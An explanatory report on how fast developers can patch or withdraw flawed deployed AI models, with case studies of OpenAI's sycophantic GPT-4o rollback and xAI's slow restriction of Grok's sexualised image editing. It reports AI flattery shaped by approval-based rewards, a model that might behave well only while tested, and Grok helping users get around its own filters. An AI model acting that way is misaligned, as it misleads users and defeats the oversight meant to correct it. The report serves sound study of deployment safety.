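# How quickly a flawed deployed AI model can be withdrawn or patched

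## What has to happen before a flawed model stops doing harm

AI developers often discover a fault in a model only after people have started using it. They can then patch the model, which means correcting or masking the fault while the model stays in service, or withdraw it and end access to it. How fast either option works depends heavily on who holds copies of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's approval.

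### Who holds the copies

A model's release mode, the way it reaches users, determines where its copies are. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. People use it through an app, and other companies' software uses it through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. Neither gives users the weights. When a cloud company resells access, it may run the model itself, and the developer then needs that company to act. A model or AI feature inside a phone, toy or car is harder to correct because the fix may require a software update that the owner has to install. Open-weight models are the hardest to correct because anyone can download, copy and run them.

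Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples on a similar scale. Users could reach the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application, other software could call Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API, and anyone could download Meta's Llama 4. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) places control highest for hosted services and lowest for published weights. It compares this range to one familiar to Internet lawyers, which runs from cloud services through closed-source apps to open-source software. A device feature probably belongs near closed-source apps.

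A model can be released in several ways at once. Stability AI ran the image model Stable Diffusion in its own application, DreamStudio, and also offered the model for download. Adding a filter to DreamStudio does not affect downloaded copies.

### Why the speed of correction matters

Part of the case for releasing models is that developers learn from their use. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment." OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that releasing models helps safety if AI progress is continuous, because each system is enough like the next for developers to learn from its failures. If progress came as a single jump, developers could only practice for it and treat existing systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2.

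*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons why testing before release cannot catch every problem. Some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or inventive attackers, and some harms take time to build up. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users can also extend a model's abilities after testing by attaching new tools.

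All this supports release only if developers can correct the flaws they find before those flaws do much damage. OpenAI accepts this condition in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which pairs testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. But the company drew that lesson from limited internal use, which is about the easiest setting for pausing a model. The condition is harder to meet when a model has outside customers, and harder still when its weights are published.

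### Four delays

The time between a fault's first harm and its last divides into detection, decision, technical removal and residual use.

Detection ends when someone at the responsible company learns of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues list ways the company can find out, including automatic monitoring of requests and answers, repeated tests of the live model, outside researchers, user complaints and the press. Adding alarms does not always help, because staff who see many false alarms begin to dismiss real ones. A developer that has published its model's weights has fewer ways to find out, because it cannot monitor what people do with their own copies.

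Once the company knows about the problem, it has to choose a response and order it, and the delay at this stage depends more on who has authority to act than on engineering. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names who may act. They give the example of Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. They also report that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, credited preparation with cutting red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts to misbehave after one in the morning, the security team finishes its analysis by five, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, as the plan allows. Practice may shorten the delay too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA that calls for regular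 safety drills. Some failures happen too fast for any human decision. O'Brien and colleagues cite the faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. They favour automatic triggers where the threat and the threshold are both clear.

Technical removal starts with the order and ends when the main service no longer shows the fault. O'Brien and colleagues split this work into containment, which limits the spread, and remediation, which repairs the cause. Containment can be as simple as disabling one account. Remediation may mean changing the model, then testing that the repair works and has not introduced a new fault. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has contained a problem long before it has fixed it.

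Residual use is any use of the flawed version that continues after the official correction. Some customers' software keeps calling a pinned version, a dated version that stays the same when newer ones appear. Some owners never update their devices. People who downloaded the weights still have them, and others have derivatives, which are models made from the original by further training, merging or compression. Unlike the other delays, which end when the company finishes a task, residual use ends when the last user stops, and the company may have no way of knowing when that is.

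### A formula for harmful exposures

A simple formula puts the delays on one scale:

H = (U × s × D) + (s × R)

H is the number of harmful exposures, U is the number of uses per day, and s is the share of uses in which the fault does harm. D is the number of days until the official correction, which covers detection, decision and technical removal. R is the total number of residual uses.

The following table uses invented round numbers to show how the formula behaves. Each column starts with the same popularity and the same fault. In the hosted case, a few customers make 10,000 calls a day to a pinned version for another 10 days. In the device case, a tenth of all use continues for 60 days on devices without the update. In the published-weights case, the publisher takes down its download page as fast as the host acts, but half of all use continues on existing copies for 300 days, until people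 move to newer models.

| Invented example | Hosted model | Device feature | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per day (U) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful share (s) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Days until official correction (D) | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Harmful exposures before correction | 200 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Residual uses (R) | 100,000 | 6,000,000 | 150,000,000 |
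| Harmful exposures from residual use | 10 | 600 | 15,000 |
| Total (H) | 210 | 3,600 | 15,200 |

Suppose each company now halves its time to correction. The total for the hosted model falls from 210 to 110, the total for the model on devices from 3,600 to 2,100, and the total for the published weights only from 15,200 to 15,100. On these numbers, a faster correction by the publisher makes almost no difference. The effort would do more good before release, when the publisher can still test the model or hold it back.

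The formula assumes that the harmful share stays the same after the correction, which is doubtful. Some people may keep a flawed copy because of the flaw, for instance to generate images that the corrected version blocks. If the harmful share were ten times higher among people still using the flawed version, the 15,000 would become 150,000. The share could also be much lower if most of them use it for work in which the flaw never shows.

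Counting exposures also treats them as equal, so it suits frequent, modest harms better than rare, severe ones. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulated it widely. That counts as one exposure, and containment has already failed, although new restrictions may still prevent the next one. The formula also omits what a system leaves behind in an organisation's records and habits, a residue that Frimpong (2026) named in *AI Debris*.

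### The tools, from fastest to slowest

A company that hosts a model has six main ways to correct it. O'Brien and colleagues give no times for their tools, so the order here is a rough one based on how much work and deliberation each tool usually takes.

1. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, requires only an edit to a text. The edit changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone. The faulty tendency is still there and may resurface in long or unusual conversations. Customers who reach the model through the API and write their own instructions may see no improvement.

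2. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Tightening an existing classifier is quick, while building one for a new kind of fault takes longer. The main model can still produce the harmful answer, so whatever the classifier misses gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers have made safeguards more robust, yet attackers still get past them at a high rate.

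3. Restricting a feature removes one thing that the model can do for users, such as browsing the web, calling other software or holding a long conversation. The rest of the service continues with the same weights. Even a narrow restriction can break a customer's product: if the developer shortens the amount of text that the model accepts, every longer request fails.

4. A rollback replaces the new version with the one that ran before it, as OpenAI did with a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It removes faults that arrived with the update and brings back any that the older version had. It is also less simple for AI agents, programs that take actions over many steps. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure, since a company may have to restore the agent's memory, its tool versions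 and its settings along with the old instructions. If the agent has already written to outside systems, somebody has to reverse those actions one by one, and some of them are irreversible.

5. Retraining changes the weights, so it is the only tool of the six that can repair the cause of a new fault while keeping the new model. Even so, it may not remove what it targets. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the underlying capability in place. Copies of the old weights stay as they were.

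6. Shutdown ends access to the model. As a technical step it may be among the quickest, because an operator can cut off access or even the power. It comes last because companies find it the hardest to choose. It also leaves customers without a service, and it does nothing about copies on other people's machines.

### Deployment corrections and the customers who depend on a model

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses by what the developer restricts, and call them "deployment corrections". Their five classes are:

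- restrictions on users, such as blocking some people or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, which include filtering answers and retraining the model to remove a dangerous ability;
- restrictions on use cases, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

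The system prompt has no entry in their table, and rollback appears mainly as a fallback for customers. The scheme adds the first two classes, which act on the model's users without changing the model. A summary in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes blocking users as one of the fastest responses and shutdown as a last resort. Blocking works against deliberate misuse but is little help when the fault shows up in ordinary conversations. A later list in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes revoking API access, freezing customers' fine-tuning (further training of the model on new data), and returning to a version known to be safe.

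Developers can combine the classes. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company caps everyone's requests after agents running on its model take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country, but it exempts approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. The exemption reflects the paper's main worry about correction in practice, which is that shutting down a model can break the products other businesses have built on it and send those businesses to a competitor, and in some industries could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as more people adopt models for more sensitive work. They suggest that developers write the right to make corrections into their contracts and agree on backup systems with customers in advance. They concede that customers may neglect the backups, and that a contract settles who is liable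 but doesn't prevent the damage.

Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay shows how fast a company can move when almost nobody depends on the system. Tay began posting on Twitter on a Wednesday in March 2016. Users soon got it to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down early on Thursday, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline*. O'Brien and colleagues put the time from launch to shutdown at 16 hours. Most of Tay's messages were gone from its account by Thursday afternoon, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016).

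Meta's public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, was online for three days, or two by Gizmodo's count. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* dates the release to 15 November 2022 and the removal to 17 November. The removal followed an outcry over plausible but false answers, described in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). In an account reproduced by Willison (2023), the team wrote that they were eight overstretched people and had put out the demo, without checks, to learn what scientific questions people would ask. Meta had no product plans for the model. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, attributed the removal to the team's distress at abuse on Twitter, so public pressure seems to have sped up the decision. O'Brien and colleagues note that in both cases the system had not been available long enough for much to depend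 on it, and caution that companies may be slower to pull a model that runs inside other people's products.

Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo after three days. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes Meta as saying that the models remained available to researchers. Almost two weeks after the launch, Snoswell and Burgess wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that anyone could still use the model's code.

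O'Brien and colleagues' scheme covers only models to which the developer or another upstream company still controls access, and they call its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do that a publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A publisher can stop offering a model on its own website, as Google did with its Gemma model in November 2025, but people can still run copies they have downloaded. The publisher can also release corrected weights but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cannot guarantee that users will adopt them.

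## OpenAI's rollback of a flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model that was then the default in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said.

This fault is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In one user's screenshot, ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) described a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and whom ChatGPT praised for their clarity and self-trust. Some of the examples that spread online were jokes or tests like this one, so they are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT gave sincere users such answers.

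### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and gave the dates in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

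Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that the rollback had reached all free users overnight and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The lengths below are approximate because OpenAI gives days and not hours.

| Stage | Dates in April 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of the update | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | 1 day |
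| Full release to prompt change | Friday 25 to late Sunday 27 | 2 to 3 days |
| Prompt change to start of rollback | Late Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | Less than 1 day |
| Rollback | Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | 1 day |
| First user affected to last user restored | Thursday 24 to Tuesday 29 | About 5 days |

It is hard to say when detection ended. An article in The Decoder dated 26 April quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promising a fix. He therefore knew of the problem at least a day before the company acted, though perhaps not how bad it was. Some of OpenAI's own testers had been uneasy before the release. This suggests that OpenAI spent most of the five days deciding that the fault was serious enough to act on. An instant rollback would have shortened the five days by about one, and holding the update back would have avoided them entirely.

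### How training produced the flattery

To make an update, OpenAI trains a model on good example answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

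The April update combined several changes, including some to incorporate feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights of the training signals can push a model towards flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 70% of the weight and user approval the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If the main signal carries 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favour flattery. Several small changes could together have this effect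 even if none would alone. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report much the same diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

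### Why the update passed review

OpenAI's review included offline evaluations, which scored the model on prepared sets of questions, and separate safety evaluations, which could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people using the current version.

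The offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a model can also flatter users who mean no harm.

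The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, but OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was sound. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

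People can also enjoy a single flattering answer but tire of flattery later. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalls feeling good when ChatGPT called her material "amazing", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. A short test mostly captures the first reaction. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

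Accounts of the vibe checks differ. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If this is right, OpenAI had diagnosed the problem before the release and understated this in its own account. In both accounts, the company launched the update because the numbers were good, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

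Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company should have had tests for sycophancy. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he also asks what such tests would have shown. They might not have changed the decision, since OpenAI released the update despite a warning from people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour. A test score might have carried more weight than their impressions, especially if a bad score automatically stopped the launch.

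### What the prompt change could do

OpenAI's first correction, late on Sunday, changed only the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote that the original system message had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one had instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

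This made a single sentence in the prompt look like the cause of the fault. Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the sentence was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the sentence had been in the prompt long before the fault appeared.

The new system prompt could only reduce the flattery, because training had changed the model's weights in a way that made flattering answers more likely, and the prompt didn't alter those weights. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar argument. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said system prompts were too blunt a tool for something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

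Adler also told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may get one that avoids sycophancy only when it would be obvious. Such a fix would reduce complaints but make the remaining sycophancy harder to find.

The prompt change was still worth making because OpenAI could apply it within hours of deciding that something was wrong. OpenAI said the change was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it did not give a measurement of how well the change worked in either of its posts.

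### Why the rollback took a day, and what it restored

OpenAI already had the earlier version, so it did not have to train or design anything. It said the rollback took 24 hours because it was keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. The posts give no more detail, but it may have taken that long because ChatGPT had 500 million users a week and OpenAI had to change the model while people were using it. Moving users in groups lets engineers catch a failure before it reaches everyone. Starting with free users would fit that approach, though OpenAI did not give a reason for the order.

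OpenAI went back to a late-March update, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this included GG. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public only that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior".

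After the rollback, a CNN reporter (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It entertained the idea metaphorically, then told her that no evidence supported it literally. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, began its answer with "Nah". One exchange proves very little, but ChatGPT's answer is what one would expect if the rollback had reduced its tendency to flatter without removing it.

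### Whether the fault reached API customers

Developers could call either a pinned version of GPT-4o or chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that OpenAI pointed to newer versions as ChatGPT changed.

The April update did not affect customers who had pinned an earlier version of the model. Cheng, a researcher testing models for sycophancy, told VentureBeat that the GPT-4o API her team used served a version from late 2024.

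Reports conflict on whether the flawed update reached API customers who used the alias. The Decoder wrote on 26 April that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which would mean that it did. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* fit Neowin's report better, because the entry for the March update names the alias and the entry for 25 April does not mention the API.

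The Decoder was probably describing how the alias normally worked, and OpenAI probably withdrew the update before pointing the alias to it. If so, those customers stayed on the March version throughout, which is also the version OpenAI restored for ChatGPT users.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, hallucination or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and let users choose among several default personalities.

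Users could choose a personality by the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI's release notes became more informative. In August 2024 the company had announced an update to GPT-4o while admitting that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. A June 2025 entry on ChatGPT's voice mode lists known limitations, including lower audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the system prompt that affected only the model's default personality. But the entries for updates to its GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant models, between February and May 2026, list no limitations.

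OpenAI's internal monitoring appears to have caught a later problem more quickly. On 6 June 2025 the company announced that it was rolling back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. In April, the company had acted amid a public outcry. OpenAI did not say in the June announcement whether the monitoring was new.

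Whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over behaviour is harder to judge, because its release notes cover only the updates it shipped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But they also describe an October 2025 memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it more often, so OpenAI still had the incentive that helped HH through review.

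### How far the case counts as a success

If the HH update was at fault, the correction went well. OpenAI replaced the model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and almost no one went on using the flawed version because ChatGPT users could not keep it. Few developers of widely used software could expect to do much better once they had decided to act. But the update had already passed every stage of review and reached all of ChatGPT's users.

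If the fault was ChatGPT's broader tendency to validate whatever people told it, the correction took months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace early signs to March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were then looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. After the rollback, the March version was the default again until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT in some form until February 2026.

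The quick response in April also depended on how obvious the flattery was. VentureBeat reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and that later systems would flatter more skilfully. A less visible mistake at OpenAI lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 the company unintentionally lowered the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in its "Extended" setting, and it did not restore the old level until 4 February, 25 days later, even though this was only a change to a setting on servers it controlled.

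## Grok's slow restriction of sexualised image editing, January 2026

Once OpenAI decided to replace its flattering GPT-4o update, it did so in about a day. Elon Musk's company xAI had just as much control over its chatbot, Grok, a hosted model that the public used mainly through X, the social network Musk also owns. But when people began using Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and children without consent, xAI took more than two weeks to announce a restriction covering all X users. Investigators were still getting such images from Grok in November 2026.

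People could use Grok on X or through a separate Grok app and website. On X, they could mention Grok's account and it would reply publicly with text or an image. Several of xAI's restrictions applied only on X.

### Two weeks of partial restrictions

The complaints began after xAI added a button just before Christmas 2025 that let users alter any image on X, according to an AFP story in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. The Independent says the feature arrived on 29 December. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* dates the first reports of misuse to late 2025, so the problem was public by the end of December.

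Musk at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Journalists who asked about the problem initially received only the reply "legacy media lies", the Associated Press reported in PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

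An early change removed the media tab from Grok's account. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* dates this to before 5 January, when the British regulator first contacted X. Removing the tab made the images harder to browse but did not stop Grok from producing them. The more substantial restrictions came in the second week of January.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
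| 8 to 9 January | Only paying users could generate or edit images through Grok on X | Paying users, and the separate app and website |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user | The separate app and website |
| 14 January | Grok on X would no longer generate such images of real people in countries where they are illegal | Countries where they are legal |

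X announced the last two restrictions together, in a statement that DW quotes. The paywall came 11 days after 29 December, and the wider limits came 16 days after that date.

### Tests after the announcement

The behaviour continued after the limits were announced. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on 15 January that several reports suggested the block on editing was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that users could easily get around it. The separate app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

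When Reuters tested Grok in February, Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the testers told it that those people had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026). FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports that shortly before Virginia sued in November, state investigators found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs into sexualised images and sometimes helped users get around its own filters.

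The British regulator, Ofcom, gives a more favourable account of the separate service. In an October statement, it said that around the time Ofcom opened its investigation in January, xAI had blocked people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing on that service. Both accounts could be true if the block existed but often failed.

Tests like those by Reuters and Virginia show that the fault can still occur, but not how common it is. Grok may refuse far more of these requests than it did in December, but no outside test has established a date when the behaviour stopped. Almost eleven months after the feature arrived, xAI had still not completed the technical removal.

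### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. With AI help, it classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and marked 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. Scaled up, that gives 3,002,712 images, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This is about 273,000 a day over 11 days.

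The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. This figure is a minimum and excludes images of men, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

The sample was so large that sampling error could change CCDH's total by only about 1%, but the definition of "sexualised" matters much more. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not examine the original photographs, the users' requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images show adults who were happy to appear in them, as Musk evidently was. Three million is an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown.

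CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children, or about 2,100 a day. That estimate must be based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture add further uncertainty.

At CCDH's average rate, Grok made about 1.1 million sexualised images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact with X and the paywall. The real number could be higher or lower because use probably varied from day to day. Neither count covers the period after the paywall, so neither shows how much the paywall helped. Later restrictions did not affect images already in circulation.

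### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had acted much faster six months earlier. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public replies on X. The company blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been "active for 16 hrs", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes an xAI statement that the update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Sixteen hours later was mid-afternoon on Tuesday in California and early evening on the US east coast. That fits reports that xAI froze Grok's account on Tuesday evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately,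 as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes. X deleted some of the posts. xAI then removed the old instructions, reworked the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

By xAI's own account, the instructions were live for 16 hours. Removing them may not have fixed the fault. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). If he was right, the old instructions had brought out a tendency already in the model's weights, and it remained there after xAI removed the instructions.

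The January problem was harder to fix precisely than the July one, when xAI could reverse a specific change. The editing feature was doing what users asked, so xAI had to separate forbidden edits from acceptable ones. Any filter that attempts this will make mistakes, which helps to explain why some forbidden edits still got through the restrictions.

This does not explain why xAI left the feature on while it worked on them. In July the company had stopped Grok's public account from posting without shutting down private chat. It could presumably have stopped the same account from posting images in January, and the paywall showed that it could cut off every non-paying user at once. Doing so would have inconvenienced people making harmless pictures, since about a third of CCDH's sample was not sexualised. But the edit button was only a few weeks old, so few people or businesses can have depended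 on it. xAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own servers, but its managers still had to decide to do so.

### Whether the delay was a choice

The company maintains that it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. It said it limited image tools to subscribers so that it could hold abusers to account. On 23 November 2026, X's Safety account called sexual content involving minors or non-consenting adults "abhorrent" and blamed users who had broken its terms, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). X also said that safety classifiers now screen both requests and finished images, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (2026). In July 2026, xAI sued a user for generating sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual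 sexualized deepfakes*.

Critics think the weak limits were deliberate. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told reporters they were "an intentional business decision". Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that Musk pressed staff to loosen Grok's content restrictions while xAI was trailing its rivals, and that the company promoted a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. It also alleges that the paywall raised X's revenue from in-app purchases on phones by 18% in a day. No court has ruled on these claims.

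The revenue figure is weak evidence of motive, because a company can profit from a restriction it introduced for other reasons. Payment records may also help identify offenders, but only after someone has made the image, so they do little to protect the person in the photograph.

Musk's posts are better evidence that the delay was in deciding to act. According to a screenshot in Virginia's complaint, he was using the feature in public by 1 January, so the company's leader knew what it could do. That does not prove he knew about the images of children. The safety team may also have been too small to push effectively for restrictions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that the team had two or three people for most of 2025.

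### What regulators have done

xAI seems to have acted faster under outside pressure than on its own judgement. Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). The paywall was in place by that Friday. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced the wider limits two days later. Malaysia and Indonesia also temporarily banned Grok that month. Some bans ended after xAI added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). With pressure coming from several sources, it is hard to say which worked.

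Formal decisions have taken far longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. But it has to issue a provisional decision first and give the company a chance to respond. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside the investigation's jurisdiction because the UK's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. Ofcom could examine how images spread on X but not how people made them in the separate Grok app.

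Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. On 14 October, after X had fixed a separate weakness in its age checks, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The investigation was still open, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). By then Ofcom had also persuaded xAI to block pornographic images for British users of the Grok service that is separate from X, which Ofcom could not investigate.

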